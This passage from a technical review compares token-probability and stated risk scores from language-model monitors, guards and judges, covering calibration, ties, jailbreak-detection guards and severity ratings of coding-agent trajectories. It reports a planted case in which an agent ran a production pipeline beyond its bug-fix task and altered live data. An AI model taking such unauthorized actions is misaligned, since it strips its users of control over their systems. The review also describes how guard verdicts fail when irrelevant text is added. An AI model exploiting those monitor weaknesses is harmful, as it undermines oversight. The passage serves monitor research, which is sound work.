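| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

The average did better than the score without reasoning in three of the five models, by at most 1.3 percentage points, but did 3.1 points worse in the largest model. Averaging recovers most of the performance lost by adding reasoning, but a developer who cares only about this threshold could skip the reasoning and save compute.

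A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Across the datasets, the token score without reasoning still caught more harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

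## The same answer scored in different prompts

Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's token score, read after the model reasoned, caught about twice as many harmful texts from the same set when the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence. A developer who wants a consistent score therefore has to decide what should stay the same and under which changes.

### Three kinds of consistency

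A score is repeatable if it stays the same when the same model gets the same input again. It has method consistency if it stays the same when the developer measures it differently, for example by rewording the prompt, reversing the options or changing the scale. Agreement means that the token score matches the label or number the model writes.

Only the token score is guaranteed to be repeatable, because the software computes it directly from the probabilities without sampling. A stated score can change from one sample to the next unless the software always picks the most likely token. Neither score is guaranteed to have method consistency, because every probability depends on the text before it. The two scores may also disagree with each other. In the backup example, the monitor's token score was 0.69 and its stated score was 85.

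Even token scores vary slightly between identical requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows such fluctuations in GPT-4.1's probabilities over two weeks when the prompt was just the letter "x". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is expected because a small change δ in a logit changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore more repeatable, even if they are badly calibrated.

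Rounding can affect a stated score more than a token score. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), it can change which token is most likely when the top two are nearly tied. If a monitor gives "85" and "60" almost equal probabilities, its stated risk could change from 0.85 to 0.60 even without sampling, while a token score would barely change.

A score can also be consistent because it ignores the evidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with ten wordings of the instruction to answer a question, keeping the request for a confidence the same. Across wordings that produced equivalent answers, the standard deviation of stated confidence averaged 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the token score P(True). When the researchers instead varied the request for a confidence, including its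 scale, the standard deviation of stated confidence rose to about 0.09.

Stated confidence also changed little when the answer itself changed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the scores of answers with different meanings. Beyond the variation among answers with the same meaning, the scores differed by an average of 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.23 for P(True). P(True) differed more when one answer was right and the other wrong (0.35) than when both were right or both wrong (0.23). The corresponding figures for stated confidence were 0.09 and 0.08, so it was stable partly because it hardly distinguished between answers.

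### One answer, three places to read its probability

Most studies that change the prompt also change the model's answer, so they can't isolate the prompt's effect on the score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang kept the answer fixed. Five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gives 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The prompt, from Tian and colleagues, asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct (the stated score). Kim and Kang marked each guess right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers.

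They then read the token probabilities of the same answer in three scoring contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's message contains the question and "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer.
- In the Answer slot, the user's message contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:" followed by the answer.
- In the Guess slot, the user's message is the full prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:" followed by the answer. The model originally wrote its answer here.

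The token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| Score | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
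| Stated | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The average calibration error hardly depends on the context because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. In the bare context, the absolute difference between the calibration errors of the stated and token scores averaged 0.304. Moving to the Guess slot changed this gap by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself.

In the bare context, the token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, while in the Guess slot it was above accuracy in all 20. If the average token score rises from 0.15 to 0.73, for example, its distance from accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.07 when the model is right 80% of the time, but grows from 0.15 to 0.43 when the model is right 30% of the time. Changing the context reversed which score was better calibrated in 8 settings, and in all 8 the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

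The effect on ranking was more consistent. The token score's AUROC was higher in the Guess slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings, and its average rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated score's AUROC stayed at 0.702, so it ranked answers better than the token score in the bare context and worse in the Guess slot. Rescaling alone would not change AUROC, so the Guess slot changed how the token score ordered the answers.

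A correction fitted in one context can fail in another. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible curve to the token scores in each context, which gave Brier scores of 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the Guess slot. When they applied each curve to the other context, both Brier scores rose to about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

### Which words in the prompt matter

To find out which part of the prompt caused the change, the researchers combined four user messages with two openings for the reply. The first two columns of figures show the token score's AUROC, and the last shows the score's average after "Guess:".

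| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Average score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Asking for only a short guess produced most of the improvement in ranking. When the answer was scored after "Guess:", also requesting a probability raised the average score but left the ranking almost unchanged. The exact contribution of each change depends on the order of the changes.

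A likely reason is that a chatbot tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability that its reply starts with "Paris" then depends both on whether Paris is the answer and on whether the reply would start with a name. Asking for a short guess removes much of the uncertainty about phrasing.

Answers also got higher token scores in the prompt that had produced them. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by asking only for a short guess. When the two answers to a question differed, the original scored 0.318 higher in the Guess slot, but the two scored about the same in the bare context. For the second set, the token score's AUROC was highest in the prompt that had produced the answers, at 0.775 compared with 0.730 in the Guess slot.

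The context mattered less in base models. Moving from the bare context to the Guess slot changed the gap between the two scores by an average of 0.140 in calibration error and 0.137 in AUROC, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 settings. But base models often ignored the requested format, so the researchers could use only 12% of the replies from one model and 16% from another. In four larger tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters, the context mattered at least as much as in the main experiment.

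The effect was also smaller when models chose a lettered option, although in this version the bare prompt already asked for a single letter. For four of the five models, the calibration gap changed by no more than 0.057. For Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on another. Changing the prompt never changed which score ranked answers better.

The choice of prompt may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Tian and colleagues, who favoured stated scores, apparently sampled their answers with a prompt that did not ask for confidence. Ni and colleagues, who found token scores better on less common questions, read those scores in a prompt that also asked how certain the model was. Kim and Kang examined 15 scoring methods from 12 published comparisons. According to the papers, six methods used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did. The papers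 did not fully specify the prompt for the other four.

### Rating an answer that someone else wrote

The same researchers tested how the model's stated confidence changes with the answer it rates. They placed a different answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. They did not tell the model who had written the answer.

The models' confidence in a correct answer depended on its wording. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and when the main form differed from the first alternative, the models gave the main form 0.152 more confidence. The main form was usually closer to the models' own answers.

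The models' confidence scores only weakly distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. On average, the reference answer scored 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers scored the same in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. Scores were low for answers that made no sense, averaging 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

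When a model had answered a question wrongly, it also gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. A stated score that works when a model rates its own answers may therefore work less well when the model rates text from other sources.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A model's token score and its written reply can even favour different labels. Suppose a monitor's probabilities for the first token of its reply are 0.40 for "unsafe", 0.18 for "safe" and 0.41 for "The". The token score favours "unsafe", but the most likely first token is "The", and the full reply might be "The command is safe because the folder is a copy".

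Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option the model chose in its written reply. They tested six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and as few as 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU exam questions, they differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

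Refusals caused many of the mismatches on survey questions. A model can give "C" the highest probability of any option letter and still write that it has no opinion. Many other mismatches involved no refusal. The prompt could also distort the token probabilities. When it contained a sample question answered with "C", Llama-2-70B-Chat gave "C" the highest first-token probability of any option letter about 85% of the time, but its written answers varied much more.

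The written answers were usually more consistent when the researchers shuffled the options, but refusals may account for some of this advantage, because a model that declines to answer every time is perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on exam questions, found that written answers were clearly more consistent in models with many mismatches, such as Gemma-7B, and about equally consistent in Mistral-7B, which had few.

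Later models still have this problem, but developers can often reduce it by writing the start of the reply. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started the model's reply with a phrase that led directly to the answer. The table gives results on MMLU without the phrase, then with it. The first token counts as valid if the model's most likely next token is an option letter, while accuracy considers only the probabilities of the letters. The calibration error uses groups that adapt to the scores, so it is not directly comparable with ECE elsewhere.

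| Model | Valid first token | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% / 99.3% | 63.1% / 68.4% | 0.206 / 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% / 97.0% | 68.9% / 69.1% | 0.246 / 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% / 61.9% | 65.1% / 66.0% | 0.173 / 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% / 41.2% | 76.4% / 79.7% | 0.187 / 0.167 |

Token scores can be useful even when the model is unlikely to begin its reply with an option letter. Phi-4's most likely first token was an option letter for only 10.7% of the questions, but the highest-scoring letter was correct for 76.4%. An option letter as the first token can also be misleading, since a reply that begins with "A" might read "A possible answer could be C".

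*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) tested how consistent prediction methods were across prompts, using newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Each model predicted how particular people would answer political surveys, with the answer options written out or lettered, in the original or reverse order. The researchers used Fleiss's kappa to measure whether the predictions stayed the same. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

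In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.60 when the model wrote a probability for each option. Allowing only valid options as the first token raised kappa for first-token probabilities to 0.53, so invalid first tokens apparently caused much of the inconsistency. But in the smallest models, kappa was higher for first-token probabilities (0.34) than for written ones (0.07).

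### What this implies for the label "unsafe"

None of these experiments compared token and stated scores for the same risk in different prompts, so applying their results to a label such as "unsafe" is an inference. The token score for a risk label is probably less sensitive to the prompt than the score for a free-text answer, because the prompt normally lists the labels and the token score compares only those. The changes for lettered options were small in four of Kim and Kang's five models, which supports this, but Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, so a developer can't rely on it.

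Renormalization cancels the effect of a prompt only if the prompt multiplies the probabilities of both labels by the same factor. Suppose a monitor reads a bare description of the command to delete the backup folder and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.040 and "safe" 0.018, for a token score of 0.69. If adding an instruction to reply with one word makes "unsafe" 10 times as likely and "safe" 30 times as likely, the score falls to 0.40 / 0.94 = 0.43, and the verdict changes from unsafe to safe although the command is the same.

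Guard models sometimes change their verdicts when the surrounding text changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a chatbot that looks up documents might do. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged chatbot replies, adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts.

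She et al. recorded only labels, not token scores. For the Llama Guard models, which answer without reasoning, a changed verdict means that the token score crossed 0.5, but it could have moved from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.99 to 0.01. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant text barely affected the F1 scores of most safety judges. An F1 score can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, so this result does not show that the judges' scores were stable.

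### Conditions for a fair comparison

Kim and Kang provide a checklist for reporting comparisons of the two scores. Together with the problems found in other experiments, it suggests these conditions for comparing risk scores:

- Both scores must describe the same event in the same case, and researchers must test them against the same label. "Is this command unsafe?" and "How likely is this command to delete a needed file?" are different questions.
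- Researchers should read the token score in the prompt that the finished system will use, including the chat template and any opening words of the reply. They should publish the whole prompt.
- Both scores should come from replies with reasoning, or both from replies without it. If one score averages several samples, the other should have a similar computing budget.
- Researchers should test several wordings for each score, both orders of the labels and more than one numerical scale, and report how much the results vary.
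- They should report the total probability of the label tokens, how often the written verdict matches the more probable label, and how many stated numbers a program could read. Refusals should count in the same way for both scores.
- If researchers correct one score with labelled cases, they should correct the other with the same cases.
- The results should include calibration and ranking, with uncertainty intervals for the difference between the scores on the same cases. If harm is rare, they should also include recall at 1% false positives.

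## Repeated numbers, ties and combined scores

A model asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 tends to repeat the same few numbers. All cases with the same number fall on the same side of any threshold, so a developer using stated scores has only a few thresholds to choose from. A large tie at the top of the scale can reduce recall at 1% false positives to zero. One remedy is to combine the two kinds of score by asking the model for a number and reading the probabilities of all the numbers it could have written.

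### Eight numbers for 872 sentences

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 872 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, and how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The model used only eight numbers: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95.

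Suppose a developer lets the model handle the confident cases, rejects the rest to a person, and wants at least 98% accuracy on the cases the model keeps. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the sentences and gave 97.9% accuracy. The next rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. No threshold fell between them because about 140 sentences had the same stated confidence.

Ties limit the developer whatever the target is, because any threshold has to keep or reject all the sentences scored 95 together, and they make up more than half of the dataset. The 98% target makes the problem look especially bad because the model narrowly missed it. At the first threshold, the model made about 14 errors on the 667 sentences it kept, and with 13 it would have met the target.

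The pattern was similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on three other datasets, which covered finer grades of sentiment, question topics, and the relevance of products to a search. On average, the five most common numbers accounted for 92% of Qwen's stated confidences and 96% of Claude's. When the models reasoned first, the shares were still 89% and 90%.

Asking for more digits doesn't solve the problem. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked for confidences with three decimals in six combinations of model and dataset. The extra digits were mostly noise, and the ranking got worse in all six. For GPT-4o mini on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, AUPRC fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is worse than guessing.

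In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three datasets in which each case has two possible answers. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the stated scores had between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared the most common level. The levels measure confidence in the predicted label, so risks of 0.10 and 0.90 count as the same level. A monitor that applies its threshold to the risk itself can have up to twice as many levels, which is still very few.

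### How the curve between thresholds changes the ranking

Ties also affect comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected. The area under this curve (AUARC) is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better. By convention, accuracy is set to 1 when every case is rejected.

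A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on this curve, and the researcher has to decide how to connect them. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from each point to the next. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

The choice can make a large difference. Take a model that answers each question four times, with the share of answers that agree as its confidence. In 80% of the cases all four answers agree, and 70% of these cases are correct. In the other 20% the answers partly disagree, and 45% are correct. If all the partly agreeing cases have the same score, the only useful threshold rejects these 20% and raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.70. The two areas are

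stepwise: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.69

linear: 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.70)/2 + 0.8 × (0.70 + 1.00)/2 = 0.815.

Because the tied cases all have the same score, the developer can't use it to choose which ones to reject. Rejecting some of them at random would leave accuracy at about 0.70, but the linear curve shows accuracy rising steadily from 0.70 to 1 as the developer rejects more of them.

In the actual experiment, this choice reversed much of the ranking. The table shows Qwen3-32B's averages over the four datasets, with each method's rank in brackets.

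| Score | Linear AUARC | Stepwise AUARC | Share of cases with the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 100% |
| Stated | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 92% |
| Stated, with two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 93% |
| Average of four stated scores | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 45% |
| Token | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0% |

The token score had almost no ties, so its area stayed the same, but agreement among answers fell from first place to last. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code of several earlier studies and found that linear interpolation was common, so some published rankings may favour methods with many ties.

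They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is right for a developer who uses a fixed threshold but slightly too strict for one willing to reject a random part of a tied group. Between two ordinary thresholds, random rejection gives an accuracy close to the straight line. The only part of the line it can't achieve is the final stretch, where the line rises to 1.

### Taking the expected number

The combined score from Merdjanovska and colleagues also uses the digits that the model nearly wrote. It takes the probability of each possible digit at the two positions and computes the expected number:

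sum over d of 10d × P(first digit is d) + sum over d of d × P(second digit is d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. ConfTuner uses similar probabilities to train a model, but this method needs no training.

In the backup example, the monitor wrote a risk of 85. Suppose the probabilities for the first digit were 0.50 for 8, 0.30 for 6 and 0.20 for 9. After the 8, the probabilities for the second digit were 0.80 for 5 and 0.20 for 0. The expected number is

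(0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 90) + (0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 0) = 76 + 4 = 80.

For another command, the monitor also writes 85, but its first-digit probabilities are 0.50 for 8, 0.10 for 6 and 0.40 for 9. With the same second digits, the expected number is 86. The two commands have the same stated score, but the combined score ranks the second as riskier.

The formula is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. It takes the second digit's probabilities from the position after the 8, but they would be different after a 6 or a 9. If the monitor always continued a 6 with 0 and a 9 with 5, the exact expected number for the first command would be 0.50 × 84 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 95 = 79 instead of 80. To calculate the exact number, the developer would have to run the model again for each alternative first digit, because the services that release token probabilities normally do so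 only for the text the model wrote. The error is at most 9 points and usually much smaller.

The formula also requires each digit to be a separate token, and as written it cannot represent 100. Suppose a model's possible answers are 95 and 100, with a probability of 0.70 for a first digit of 9 and 0.30 for a first digit of 1. The formula counts the 1 as 10 and gives a score of about 71. A developer whose model sometimes writes 100 would have to handle that case separately.

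### More thresholds, similar calibration

The combined score produced at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, compared with at most 12 for the stated score. On the film reviews, the developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the 872 sentences instead of 39.7%, which leaves about 100 fewer for a person to read.

The table gives Qwen3-32B's averages over the four datasets. Cost is the number of tokens the model reads and writes, relative to a prompt that asks only for the label.

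| Score | AUROC | ECE | Stepwise AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Combined | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Stated, with two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |

The combined score did better than the stated score and the token score on all three measures, but its AUROC was only slightly higher than the stated score's (0.670 compared with 0.661). Breaking ties at random would leave AUROC unchanged, so the increase means the digit probabilities contained a little information about which of the tied answers were wrong. The main practical benefit of combining the scores is the larger number of thresholds.

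Calibration error hardly changed, because the expected number is usually close to the number the model writes. If a model writes 95 for answers that are correct 70% of the time, an expected number of 92 is still far too high. Random numbers, which contain no information about the answers, had a slightly lower calibration error than the combined score. A developer who needs accurate probabilities would still have to correct the combined score with labelled examples.

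Asking the model for its two best guesses, each with a probability, gave a higher AUROC and a lower calibration error than the combined score. Considering an alternative answer seems to have made the model's confidence more realistic. But 93% of the cases still had one of five scores, so this method didn't solve the problem of ties.

### Token scores close to 1

Token scores rarely tie exactly, but they can be so close together that a developer can't easily separate them. Sun and colleagues had token probabilities for two of their nine models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. Between 65% and 94% of these models' confidences in the predicted label were above 0.99. Rounding to four decimals left only 24 to 91 distinct values.

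This matters if software offers a fixed list of thresholds, for example in steps of 0.005. Scores of 0.9991 and 0.99997 both lie above 0.995, the highest threshold below 1, so the list can't separate them. Dividing their log-odds by a temperature of 4 changes the scores to 0.85 and 0.93, which it can separate. With a fitted temperature, GPT-4o mini could handle 63% to 75% of cases automatically at an error rate of 5% or less, compared with at most 5% of cases without it.

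The increase comes entirely from the fixed list of thresholds. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a developer who can set a threshold such as 0.99995 gets the same result without scaling. Scaling can spread out token scores because they still differ in later decimals, but it can't separate two cases that both received a stated score of 95.

Sun and colleagues also called the model ten times for each case, asking either ten narrower questions or ten paraphrases of the original question. They then combined the ten answers using a logistic regression fitted to labelled examples. With the narrower questions, the median number of confidence levels rose from 6 to 228, but AUPRC was higher than with a single stated score in only 4 of the 25 combinations. With paraphrases, it was higher in 9 of the 25.

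The extra calls mostly helped weaker models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-8B's AUPRC from 0.799 to 0.952. Models that were already more than 90% accurate tended to rank cases slightly worse with the extra calls, so having more distinct values does not guarantee a better ranking.

### Average ratings from model judges

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to rate replies to a user, for example from 1 to 9. The rating the judge writes is the mode, or most likely number, of its score distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode with the mean, which weights each possible rating by its probability. The study tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. A judge earned one point for giving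 the better reply the higher rating and half a point for a tie.

The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows the results on RewardBench when the judge rated each reply separately, without reasoning first.

| Judge | Accuracy, mode | Accuracy, mean | Ties with the mode | Accuracy of the mean on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

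Ties explain nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied, and each tie earned 50% credit. The mean gets 72% of those pairs right, which adds 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points to its accuracy, out of an actual gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A finer scale did little to improve results with the mode. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale, GPT-4o gave tied scores slightly more often (20% of pairs) and Llama less often (24%). GPT-4o's accuracy with the mode fell by 2.3 points. The judges did not make good use of the additional numbers, and neither did the models that Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals.

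Written reasoning reduced the benefit of using the mean because it narrowed the score distribution. When GPT-4o rated single replies on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale converted to 0–1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Removing the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points with the mean and by 2.6 points with the mode. Smaller models often still needed written reasoning when choosing directly between two replies.

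*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in 12 judges. The researchers sampled ten ratings for each reply, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating less than 80% of the time. Ties were also frequent. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.3-70B rated the better reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both replies the same rating in 42.5% of pairs.

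Weighting the ratings by their probabilities generally matched or improved accuracy on pairs, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. It worked less well for Qwen3-14B, whose token probabilities predicted quality poorly. It failed for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge replies, because Prometheus didn't follow the prompt for this kind of rating. A simple classifier trained on each model's activations worked for both.

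Girrbach and colleagues also tested a token score, the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a reply was good. This score did well at choosing the better of two replies, but it agreed less closely with ratings from people or GPT-4. Most of its values were near 0 or 1, so it couldn't show that a reply was mediocre. An expected rating can show this directly, because the judge can put most of its probability on the middle of the scale.

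### Number tokens for detecting jailbreaks

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an expected number to score unsafe text. It is a guard that decides whether a prompt is a jailbreak before the chatbot answers. The guard uses an ordinary chatbot, by default the one it protects, with no additional training. Each whole number from 0 to 100 is a single token for this model, so the guard can read all 101 probabilities at once and doesn't have to treat digits as independent.

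The guard scores each prompt in four steps:

1. One request asks the model to grade how malicious the prompt is, and another asks how harmless it is. Both contain a list of categories and several graded examples.
2. For each request, SelfGrader takes the logits of the 101 numbers at the position where the grade would begin and turns them into probabilities.
3. It keeps the most likely fifth of the numbers, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes the expected grade.
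4. It averages the malicious grade with 100 minus the harmless grade, and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50.

If the expected malicious grade is 70 and the expected harmless grade is 60, the score is (70 + (100 − 60))/2 = 55, so the guard blocks the prompt. The two grades need not add up to 100, because they come from separate requests. Combining them this way reduces the effect of a model's tendency to give high numbers whatever the question.

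With Llama-3-8B as both chatbot and guard, SelfGrader let through 13% of jailbreak prompts on average across six kinds of attack, and blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard let through 71% of the same jailbreak prompts. GradientCuff, which analyses the model's gradients, let through 9%, but it blocked many more harmless prompts than SelfGrader and took 19 seconds per prompt, compared with SelfGrader's 0.8 seconds.

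The share of attacks that succeed is less informative, because the chatbot refuses most of these prompts even without a guard. SelfGrader reduced the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply from 10.0% to 1.3%, but the results varied widely between attacks. On MultiJail, which translates harmful requests into other languages, SelfGrader let through 52% of the prompts, and the success rate was 4.4% with or without it.

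The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Version | Jailbreak prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.0% | 1.9% |
| Without graded examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Malicious grade only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Harmless grade only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

The graded examples were essential, so the score depends heavily on how the prompt describes the scale. The last two rows are harder to interpret because every version used a threshold of 50. The malicious grades alone may have been too high for all prompts, and a higher threshold might have blocked fewer harmless ones. The comparison would show that two grades rank prompts better than one only if the versions blocked the same share of harmless prompts.

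### Which providers release token probabilities

Like a token score, an expected number requires access to token probabilities, which developers' documentation calls logprobs (short for log probabilities). The leading companies now restrict this access, but anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read all the probabilities. Sun and colleagues report that seven of their nine models did not provide them. One of those seven was the open model Llama-3.1-8B, so the count partly reflects the services the researchers used.

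OpenAI provides token probabilities only when its models answer without reasoning first. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities unless the reasoning setting is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released to developers on November 17, 2026.

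Google offered token probabilities and later began withdrawing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service. Later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that they had stopped working for version 2.5 as well.

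Anthropic lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but this interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns an empty field, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Merdjanovska and colleagues also couldn't get token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service.

Some services return the probability of the token the model wrote but not those of the alternatives. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that requesting two or more alternatives from several GPT-5 models gave an error. If the model writes "8" with a probability of 0.50, a developer can't tell whether the rest went to 9 or to 2, and so can't calculate an expected number. For the same reason, the developer can't renormalize a token score over "safe" and "unsafe".

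Without token probabilities, a developer can roughly estimate the expected number by averaging several sampled scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging four samples raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705 and reduced the share of cases with one of the five most common values from 96% to 42%. This cost about four times as much as a single score. Asking once for two guesses cost much less and gave an AUROC of 0.710. It also reduced the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.131, while averaging left it almost unchanged. But with two guesses, 95% of cases still had one of the five most common values, so a developer who needs a precise threshold has to pay for the extra samples.

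## Rating the actions of AI agents

The harm in a message lies mostly in its words, which a guard model can read in full, but the harm in an agent's action depends on what the action does. In the backup example, the same command to delete the folder is harmless if another copy exists and disastrous if none does.

Researchers have had models rate single actions, such as a shell command or a click on a web page, and whole trajectories, which are records of everything an agent wrote, did and got back. Most researchers collected severity ratings stated by the model or labels such as "unsafe", and few used scores computed from token probabilities.

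### Severity ratings for coding sessions

Apollo Research had 16 models state a score from 1 to 10 for the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent trajectories. The team had planted failures such as an exposed password, an unwanted deletion or an ignored instruction in real coding sessions. The models got each trajectory in full and a scoring guide for one type of failure, but no information about what the team had planted or where.

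Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the trajectories best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities. GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean error, at 0.90 points on the ten-point scale. Both figures measure agreement with the panel of models that set the reference severities.

Good average results hid large disagreements about individual cases. In one session, the user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran the full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the session 2, Opus 4.8 rated it 5, and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. Sonnet 4.6 had identified the violation but discounted it because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. The models therefore disagreed partly about how much a good result excuses an unauthorized action, and a scoring guide could settle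 that question.

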